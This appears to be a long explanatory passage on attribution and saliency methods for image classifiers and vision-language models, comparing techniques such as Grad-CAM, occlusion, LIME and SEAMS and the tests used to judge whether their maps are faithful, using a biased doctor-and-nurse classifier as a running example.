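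Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the result picks out a cat's stripes, ears and eyes. For the woman, it would sharply outline both the tube and the edge of the collar. But the sharp lines come from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes, so they don't show whether the tube or the collar raised the score.

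### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion tests directly whether a region is necessary. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a patch over the picture and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. The contribution of a region $R$ is the drop in score when a patch covers it:

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

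In the invented network, covering only the coat or only the stethoscope doesn't change the "doctor" score, because the other is still visible. Covering the hair raises the score from 1 to 2, so the hair's contribution is −1. The map therefore identifies the cause of the mistake but shows zero contribution from the coat and stethoscope.

A patch big enough to cover the coat and the stethoscope together would lower the "doctor" score by 2. On real photographs, Ancona and colleagues also needed larger patches to get maps that focused on the main subject. Smaller patches give finer resolution, but they miss evidence that appears more than once in the picture and require more runs of the network. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel image with non-overlapping 16 by 16 patches takes 196 runs, compared with 50,176 for single pixels.

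LIME (2016) hides different combinations of regions in a picture and fits a linear model to the network's scores, with one coefficient for each region. With all eight combinations of coat, stethoscope and hair weighted equally, the coefficients for "doctor" are 1, 1 and −1, which in this case equal the Shapley values. The coat and stethoscope therefore get credit as well as the hair. But the linear model predicts a score of 1.5 for the whole picture, while the true score is 1, because a sum can't represent the fact that either the coat or the stethoscope is enough. LIME normally gives more weight to combinations that hide little. As this weighting gets stronger, the coefficients move towards the 0, 0 and −1 that occlusion gives, so whether the coat gets any credit can depend on a setting that few people report.

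RISE, from 2018, also uses many random masks but fits no model. A pixel's value is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. In the invented network, with each feature visible half the time, the coat and the stethoscope get 1.5 for "doctor" and the hair gets 0.5. The average over all masks is 1, so 0.5 means the hair lowers the score, but on a heat map it looks like weak support. RISE and LIME need only the network's outputs, so they work on a system whose weights are secret, but they often need thousands of runs for one photograph.

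### Masks by search and by training

Instead of averaging over random masks, one can look for the best mask. SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues proposed, does this with gradients. It starts with a faint mask over the whole picture and measures how far the chosen output $g$ has moved from its original value. Then it adjusts the mask to reduce

$$\lVert g(\text{masked picture}) - g(\text{picture})\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

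where $\alpha$ is the share of the picture that may stay visible and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large share. Because the pixels compete for a limited total, most of them end up either fully visible or fully hidden. With 500 rounds of adjustment, one photograph took 6,000 runs of the network and 49 seconds on a graphics card from 2020.

The result is a sufficient set, which depends on what the mask must preserve. In the invented network, the hair alone is enough to keep the answer "nurse", but it would raise the probability from 73% to 95% because the evidence for "doctor" is gone. To keep the probability at 73%, the mask must also include the coat or the stethoscope, and the penalty on size favours the stethoscope because it is smaller. The coat would then be dark on the map, although including it instead would work equally well.

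When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search from different random starts, the masks for the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for two networks of different designs correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. The search is therefore stable enough that most of that gap can be attributed to the networks.

Other methods search over whole regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, cut a picture into 64 regions and score a set of regions $S$ by two quantities:

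$$\text{sufficiency} = f(S \text{ alone}) \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - f(\text{everything except } S)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the answer. For the answer "nurse", the woman's hair scores high on both sufficiency (0.95) and necessity (0.88). The stethoscope scores 0.12 and 0.27, and the 0.27 is only the probability that the network did not assign to "nurse" on the original image.

A greedy search adds regions one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. This takes about 4,000 runs per picture and can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues propose TRACE, which draws random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring sets, makes their regions more likely in the next draw, and repeats. In the main experiments, the score used to choose sets measures only sufficiency. On a ResNet-101, starting the greedy search from a TRACE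 set raised the insertion score, which measures sufficiency, from 0.841 to 0.848 on pictures the network had classified correctly. The deletion score, which measures necessity and should be low, worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. As in the earlier example of the max and min networks, a search for sufficient evidence need not find necessary evidence.

Searching for a new mask for each image is slow, so some researchers train a second network to predict the mask. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) introduces an explainer network that produces a mask for every class in one pass. The explainer is trained to make masks that are small and smooth, that let the original classifier label the visible part correctly, and that leave the classifier as uncertain as possible about the hidden part.

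Stalder and colleagues tested whether such masks are specific to a class. They used a VGG-16 and photographs from VOC-2007, where one picture can contain several kinds of object. On pictures of cats, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. The table shows the average probability of "cat" when only the part under a mask was visible.

| Method | Under the "cat" mask | Under the "dog" mask |
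|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 61% | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 44% | 9% |
| RISE | 50% | 42% |

RISE's two masks were nearly interchangeable, partly because RISE produces large masks. The trained explainer and Grad-CAM would better show why the woman got one label and not the other.

One weakness of a trained explainer is that it predicts a mask using what it learned from other pictures. In one photograph of a horse, the explainer's mask spread to the bars below the animal, while the masks of four other methods stayed mostly on the horse. Either the classifier or the explainer may have learned to associate bars with horses. The same doubt would apply to hair in the doctor and nurse pictures. Stalder and colleagues also train the explainer on the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers, and assume that the classifier does very well on its training pictures. If the classifier called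 a female doctor a nurse, training would push the explainer towards whatever could have produced the answer "doctor".

### Transformers and vision-language models

A token is the list of numbers that a vision transformer makes from one patch of the image. For each token, an attention layer computes a set of positive weights that sum to 1 and determine how much that token takes from each of the others. The network computes these weights on every run, so obtaining them requires no extra computation. When drawn over the image, they look very much like an attribution map.

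They aren't one, because a weight states how much a token contributes to the mixture and not what that contribution does to the score. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, write out the direct contribution of token $p$ to an output $c$. In slightly adapted notation, it is

$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \alpha^{l}_{j,p}\; e_c^{\top} W^{l}_{o,j} W^{l}_{v,j}\, h^{l-1}_p$$

The sums run over the layers $l$ and the separate attention units, or heads, $j$ in each layer. The attention weight is $\alpha$. The rest of the expression transforms the token's content $h$ with two grids of learned weights, then measures its effect on output $c$ with the list of weights $e_c$.

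Suppose a patch of hair has an attention weight of 0.6 and its content has an effect of −0.5 on the "doctor" score, while a patch of stethoscope has a weight of 0.1 and an effect of 4. Each patch contributes its weight times its effect, so the hair contributes −0.3 and the stethoscope contributes 0.4. A map of attention weights would make the hair six times as bright as the stethoscope and would not show that the hair lowers the "doctor" score. The "doctor" and "nurse" maps would also be identical, because both class scores use the same weights.

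Information also mixes as it moves through the layers. A token that began as a patch of collar may carry information about hair by the tenth layer, so attention to it is then partly attention to hair. Attention rollout, from 2020, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate this mixing. It still doesn't account for the content of the tokens and gives the same map for every class.

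Methods that use the class score avoid that problem. LeGrad, from 2025, uses the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation, which needs new rules here because attention multiplies one computed quantity by another. For the product 2 × 2 = 4, for example, multiplying the gradient by the input assigns 4 to each factor, which gives a total of 8 rather than 4. Many of these methods assign one value to each patch. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is as coarse as a Grad-CAM cell on VGG-16, so the stethoscope and the collar would usually share a value again.

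Vision-language models, which write a reply to a picture and a text, add another difficulty. They produce the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own score. If such a model describes the photograph with "She is a nurse", the score of "nurse" depends on both the picture and the word "she", which the model has already written. A map of the picture's direct contribution to "nurse" could leave the woman's face and hair dark, because the information about her gender reached "nurse" through "she".

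Gong and colleagues handle one case of this, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They multiply the attention weights between the image and the reasoning by those between the reasoning and the answer, and use the product in place of $\alpha$. They chose a method limited to direct contributions because it needs no extra runs of the model, though they acknowledge that it may not be the most faithful one.

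Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to cases where a model had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, only the regions that TRACE selected corrected its answer in 255 of 270 cases. This is useful for repairing errors but is weaker evidence about their cause, because the search tries many masks and keeps the one that works best.

### How the methods compare in 2026

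Recent comparisons mostly use deletion and insertion scores. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with those the method ranks highest, and averages the probability of the class along the way, so a low score is good. Insertion adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order, so a high score is good. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues computed both scores on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using the classes predicted by the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements.

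| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| LeGrad | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| MDA (searches for the best order of patches) | 0.16 | 0.61 | 13.6 |
| TIS (removes sets of tokens) | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| AHA (trained explainer) | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three steps of adjustment | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

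Schinagl and colleagues propose AHA, which is trained to optimise deletion and insertion directly, so its lead on those two scores is partly a result of its training. When the methods were compared on how much the probability drops when the map dims the background, TIS did slightly better on ViT-B/16 (11.2% against 12.5%) and AHA did better on a related transformer with larger patches. AHA's speed is a clearer advantage, although every new classifier needs its own trained explainer. Its maps also follow the outlines of objects closely, but some of that sharpness may come from what the explainer's large pretrained vision network learned about objects rather than from the classifier.

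Trędowicz and colleagues also tested methods on ViT-B/16, using a measure meant to test sufficiency. They kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels with some noise, and recorded the probability of the class.

| Method | Probability with 10% of pixels kept |
|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74% |
| DAVE (a 2026 gradient method for transformers) | 56% |
| AttnLRP | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 51% |
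| iGOS++ (optimised mask) | 43% |
| LeGrad | 26% |
| Extremal perturbations (optimised mask of fixed size) | 24% |
| SmoothGrad | 14% |

LeGrad is ahead of integrated gradients in the first table and far behind it in the second, although both tables use the same type of network and the same collection of pictures. A method can rank the whole picture reasonably well without putting a sufficient set at the top. SEAMS looks for sufficient sets, so its lead here is unsurprising, as was AHA's lead on deletion and insertion. SEAMS's results vary a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

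More computation can lower the score. SEAMS scored about 80% on this measure with 50 rounds of adjustment, which took 5 seconds per picture, and 73% with 500 rounds, which took 49 seconds. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search produces a smaller mask, which leaves more of the top 10% unranked. The smaller mask may be the better explanation even though it scores lower.

For vision-language models, Gong and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 captioned photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They removed the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the model's confidence in its own reply remained, on a scale from 0 for a blank picture to 100 for the original. The score was 73.5 for raw attention weights, 58.5 for attention rollout, 52.9 for AttnLRP and 50.3 for their own method. Adding content and direction to the attention weights made a large difference.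 When they instead added the top 30% to a blank picture, AttnLRP did slightly better than their method, at 45.7 against 45.2.

Grad-CAM came last in this removal test, at 78.3, as it did on ViT-B/16. It had come close to the trained explainer on VGG-16, in the test with cats and dogs. Its poor results on transformers are a good reason to check it before applying it to a newer network, but not a reason to reject its maps of the doctor and nurse classifier, which is a VGG-16.

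## Testing whether an attribution map is true of the network

An attribution map is faithful if it accurately reflects what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces a human viewer. Suppose the biased doctor and nurse classifier called a man a doctor mainly because of his face and hair. A faithful map would highlight them, which would look like a mistake because they are bad reasons to call someone a doctor. An unfaithful map might highlight his white coat and stethoscope, and most viewers would accept it. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, warn that unfaithful maps can give people a false sense of security, because the network may be using noise or a shortcut while the map highlights sensible features.

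Scoring a map by its overlap with an outline of the object can penalise a correct map and reward a wrong one. If the outline contains the coat and the stethoscope, the faithful map of the biased network might score 10% and the unfaithful one 90%. High overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network relies on the object, which is what we made the map to find out.

Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Coats and stethoscopes have many edges, so an edge drawing of a doctor could easily be mistaken for an explanation of the answer "doctor".

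### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a map looks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. With Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures.

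In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Maps made with the gradient and with Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, however many layers were random. They cite theoretical work in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, which would explain why its maps look crisp. The published maps of the doctor and nurse classifier came from plain Grad-CAM, which passed.

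For integrated gradients, the result depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues had reported in a shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks produce similar maps. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the two maps was close to 1, where 1 means that both maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018), which traced the high correlation to two choices in the analysis. Both had helped to invent integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check.

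One choice was to take absolute values, so a pixel that goes from +0.4 to −0.4 when the weights become random counts as unchanged. The other was to include black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels an attribution of exactly zero for any network, and these shared zeros inflate the correlation considerably. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions.

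Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, and keeping the signs lowered it to 0. The 0.4 comes from multiplying by the pixel values, since two random gradients multiplied by the same picture have an average correlation of 0.42. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map regardless of the weights.

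The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation with and without signs, and the signed version drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. But a person can still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of the network have been randomized. The signed values therefore depend on the network, but an unsigned picture of them can look much the same for a trained network and one with randomized layers. This is a good reason to show positive and negative contributions in different colours.

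Another dispute concerns the pictures used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a picture was whole. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Based on this test, they see no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

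Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this is partly why they do so well.

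Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the score can't depend on the lake, whatever the top layers compute. In a ResNet-34, some connections carry a layer's input past it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, and the relevance propagation maps rightly stayed much the same. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

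Hedström et al. propose two changes to the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents them. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity comparison between two maps with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random. Hedström et al. report more reliable results with these changes, but passing the test still shows only that the map depends on the weights.

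### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion and insertion scores from the previous section test whether a map ranks the right pixels highest. For example, a biased classifier might be given a photograph of a male doctor, divided into four regions. The probability of "doctor" is 0.10 when all four are hidden. The face adds 0.55, the coat 0.15, the stethoscope 0.10 and the wall nothing, which gives 0.90 for the whole picture. A faithful map ranks the regions in that order, while a plausible but unfaithful map puts the coat and the stethoscope before the face.

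| Regions removed | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Plotting each column against the share of the picture removed gives a deletion curve. Each step has a width of 1/4, and the area under a step is its width times the average of the values at its two ends. For the faithful map, the total area is

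$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0.90+0.35}{2} + \tfrac{0.35+0.20}{2} + \tfrac{0.20+0.10}{2} + \tfrac{0.10+0.10}{2}\right) \approx 0.29$$

and for the unfaithful map it is 0.50. A low area is good, so the faithful map wins, which is the opposite of the result from measuring overlap with the coat and stethoscope. For insertion, where a high area is good, the faithful map gets 0.71 and the unfaithful one 0.50.

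Papers compute these scores differently, so their results can't be compared. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, average the class scores after each removal and stop when 15% of the pixels are gone, to keep the altered pictures from becoming too strange.

Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. If the map gave the face a thousand times as much credit as the coat, its scores would be the same as long as the ranking didn't change. A test called Sensitivity-n also checks the sizes of the attributions. It removes random sets of $n$ pixels and measures how well the sum of their attributions correlates with the drop in the network's score.

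The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using a convolutional network that was 86% accurate. The gradient multiplied by the input came first when they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, but a version of SHAP came first when they used random colours.

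They then removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good map should keep the probability high for longer. This reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to relevance propagation, did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain part of this by noting that edge-like maps give low values to large blocks of even colour, and painting over such a block removes little information. The test therefore does not measure faithfulness alone, since an edge detector can do best on it.

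They also checked whether the test ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The method with the best average score can therefore easily score worst on a particular photograph.

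### Retraining after removal

A score may drop only because the altered picture looks strange. To avoid this, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The tester makes a map for every training picture, replaces the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new network of the same design on the altered pictures. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its method, which trains a second model to produce masks, passes both ROAR and the weight-randomisation test.

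Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR no longer tests the original network, because the new one can learn to use other parts of the picture. Suppose the maps of the biased doctor and nurse classifier correctly highlight faces. ROAR would remove the faces from the training pictures, and the new network would learn to use coats and short sleeves. Its accuracy might hardly drop, in which case the correct maps would fail the test. Gevaert and colleagues add that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. For example, a network could still recognize a stethoscope from a grey patch of the same shape.

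ROAR therefore tests whether the maps mark information that the data doesn't repeat elsewhere, which differs from testing what one network uses. It also takes a lot of computation and, as Tomsett and colleagues note, can evaluate a method as a whole but not a single map.

ROAD (remove and debias), from 2022, skips the retraining, so it has the advantage of testing the original network. Poolpol and colleagues describe it as a response to evidence that fixed replacement colours distort the results. ROAD instead estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, which keeps the altered pictures closer to ordinary ones. But if a map highlights scattered pixels in the middle of a white coat, estimating them from their neighbours will restore the white.

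### Networks with a known answer

Nobody knows the right map for an ordinary network, but one can train a network on a task that can be solved only by using a known part of the picture. Yona and Greenfeld took pictures of digits and added a rectangle, an empty circle or no shape to each. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For a picture with an added shape, the map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In their examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation did this.

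They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and it alone determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. In the example maps from both methods, the fine-tuned network's attribution fell only on the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without fine-tuning showed positive attribution on both photographs.

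Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but don't report how often each method was right. Their tasks are also easier than most in one respect, because the baboon is irrelevant to every class score and a method only has to leave out what the network ignores. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, each animal matters to some class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" in such a photograph.

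Gevaert and colleagues describe a larger design by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects from one photo collection into scenes from another and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene. Because the experimenters know where they put the object, they can compare the attribution on it between the two networks.

In their own comparison, Gevaert and colleagues included a test with an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to make a network change its answer. If pasting the patch into a photograph changes the answer, a good map of the new answer should highlight the patch. Overlap between the map and the patch is a fair measure here because the experimenters know that the patch caused the change. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did significantly better than the other 12 methods on all three collections of larger photographs. Some of that lead may come from the fact that both methods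 highlight large connected areas, which match a solid patch more easily than scattered dots do.

It is uncertain how well such results carry over to ordinary networks. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make pictures for which they knew the correct map, but this limited them to very simple networks. Their results from these networks did not indicate what they later found with a more complex network and real photographs.

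### How far the tests agree

Gevaert and colleagues ran 14 attribution methods on eight image collections, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. Most of the tests correlated fairly weakly, so a map that did well on one often did not do well on another. Different versions of the same test correlated more strongly. On ImageNet, deletion scores from replacing pixels with the average colour had a correlation of 0.87 with scores from blurring them and 0.85 with scores from using random values. For insertion, the correlation between the average-colour and random-value scores was only 0.54.

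Which method scored best also depended on the test. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, on most of the tests that Gevaert and colleagues selected as consistent and not redundant. But DeepSHAP was far ahead on two of them, one that deletes whole segments of the image and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the network's answer changes.

The results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT that requires more computation, beat DeepLIFT for 60–80% of the ImageNet photographs on most tests, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better for most pictures on almost every test. Gevaert and colleagues recommend comparing methods on one's own data instead of relying on a published ranking.

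Poolpol and colleagues did something similar for breast scans. Their classifier, based on a vision transformer, sorts MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They used 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the classifier was only 57% accurate on those. They compared seven attribution methods and removed patches in four ways: making them black, making them white, giving them the lowest brightness in the scan, or leaving them out of the attention computation. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for four of the attribution methods and for a random order.

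| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed, but the table supports a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (attention rollout with gradients added) lead in every column, and the gap between them is always smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. How patches are removed has a larger effect on whether the test can distinguish methods at all. With black patches, even the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the transformer leaves the patches out, every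 method clearly beats a random order.

HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which corrects the averaging in Grad-CAM, but it scored worse than Grad-CAM here. Grad-CAM tied for first on this transformer but came last in the deletion comparisons on ViT-B/16 and on a vision-language model. A method's result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

The scans also show that a map can be faithful to the network even if it looks less plausible than others. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, every method that makes a separate map for each class highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, so a doctor choosing by eye might well have rejected it, although it had one of the two best deletion scores.

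### When a map passes one test and fails another

The randomisation and deletion tests disagree most sharply about guided backpropagation. It failed the randomisation test on ImageNet, but did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Both results can be right. The patches it ranked highest did matter to those networks, perhaps because blurring strong edges harms almost any classifier. But a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't show how a biased classifier differs from a retrained one. Putting an edge detector through the same deletion test would show how much of the good score doesn't depend on the particular network.

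Before rejecting a map because it survived randomisation, one should check that the class scores changed and that the comparison kept the signs.

A map can also pass the randomisation test and get a poor deletion score. It may be mostly noise, which changes with the weights as a good map does. Or the map may be correct, but the picture contains two pieces of evidence that are each enough, like the coat and the stethoscope in the max network, so the network's score stays high until both are gone. A fair test therefore compares the map's deletion score with those from other removal orders on the same picture, including random ones. If a map does well on deletion but badly on insertion, it has probably found regions that are necessary but not sufficient for a high network score.

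If a map does well on the deletion test but overlaps little with the object, the fault is probably in the network. Suppose the map for a photograph of a doctor ranks the face first, and hiding the face lowers the "doctor" score more than hiding the coat does, whichever reasonable replacement we use for the hidden pixels. The map is right about the face, and its implausibility is a reason to distrust the classifier. If the map instead highlights the coat, but hiding the coat changes the score little, we should distrust the map, even if it looks sensible.

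A method's average score is a poor guide when the decision is about one person, because the rankings of methods vary so much between photographs. An investigator can instead run the deletion test on the photograph in question, using several kinds of replacement for the deleted regions. This takes only a few dozen runs of the network if the regions are large.

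## Whether attributions predict how the network would behave

Changing a part of the picture that has a high attribution may not change the score, although people often assume it will. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail for every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

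An example with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the "doctor" score $f$ depends only on $x$, the visibility of a stethoscope, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as it appears in the photograph). With baseline 0 and input 1, completeness requires the attribution to $x$ to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Score $f(x)$ | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ | Change in score if $x$ falls to 0.9 | Change in score if $x$ falls to 0 |
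|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $2\lvert x - 0.5\rvert$ | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The functions $x$ and $\min(2x, 1)$ get the same attribution, but making the stethoscope slightly fainter lowers only the first. The function $2\lvert x - 0.5\rvert$ gets no attribution, although the same slight fading changes it more than the other two. With a single feature, the attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing the stethoscope entirely, but it is unreliable for smaller changes.

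### The theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the score behaves within some distance $\delta$ of the picture, such as whether making the stethoscope slightly fainter would lower the score. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the set of networks for which the answer is yes and $\mathcal{F}_0$ the set for which it is no. The user sees only the attribution $A_f$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of answering yes. The quality of the rule depends on two numbers:

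$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(A_f) \qquad\qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl(1 - h(A_f)\bigr)$$

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct yes for any network in $\mathcal{F}_1$, and specificity is the lowest probability of a correct no for any network in $\mathcal{F}_0$. Someone who ignores the map and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this kind of guessing:

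$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the set of possible networks is moderately rich, so that a network can behave one way near the picture and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The second is that the attribution depends on the network's behavior beyond the distance $\delta$ that the question covers, which means that the baseline can't lie entirely within that distance. A black baseline meets this condition for small changes to any pixel that isn't nearly black.

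A companion theorem does most of the work. For any two ways $g_0$ and $g_1$ that the score might behave near the picture, there are networks $f_0$ and $f_1$ that behave in those ways and have the same attribution:

$$f_0 = g_0 \text{ and } f_1 = g_1 \text{ near } x, \qquad A_{f_0} = A_{f_1}$$

With one feature, we can build such networks by hand. Choose any slope $s$ and any attribution $a$, and draw straight lines between the points

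$$f(0) = 1 - a, \qquad f(0.9) = 1 - 0.1s, \qquad f(1) = 1$$

Suppose $a = 1$, so that the attribution is 1. Making the stethoscope slightly fainter lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 if $s = 5$, but raises it to 1.5 if $s = -5$. The function needs only one bend, which a single ReLU unit can supply.

For many features, it is enough to consider networks that sum a separate function of each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature an attribution equal to the change in its own function. Both networks can have the same functions for the other features, so their entire attribution maps are identical.

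If a network in $\mathcal{F}_1$ and a network in $\mathcal{F}_0$ have the same map $A$, the rule returns yes with probability $h(A)$ for both. Sensitivity is then at most $h(A)$ and specificity is at most $1 - h(A)$, so specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity.

The conclusion can fail if either assumption is dropped. If every possible network is a straight line $wx + b$, the attribution and the slope are both $w$, so the attribution reveals the slope. If the baseline is 0.95 and the score is a straight line with slope $s$ from there to 1, the attribution is $0.05s$, which also reveals the slope. Akhtar and Jalwana propose choosing a baseline in the same linear region as the image. This therefore avoids the problem for small changes, but the attribution then describes only that small region.

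### Why the gradient can succeed

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the table, the gradient is the slope, and it correctly predicts the effect of lowering $x$ to 0.9 in all three rows. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it also works in general if the change is small enough. How small depends on how quickly the slope itself changes. If the slope changes by at most $L$ for each unit of $x$, then

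$$\lvert f(x + t) - f(x) - f'(x)\,t \rvert \le \tfrac{1}{2} L t^2$$

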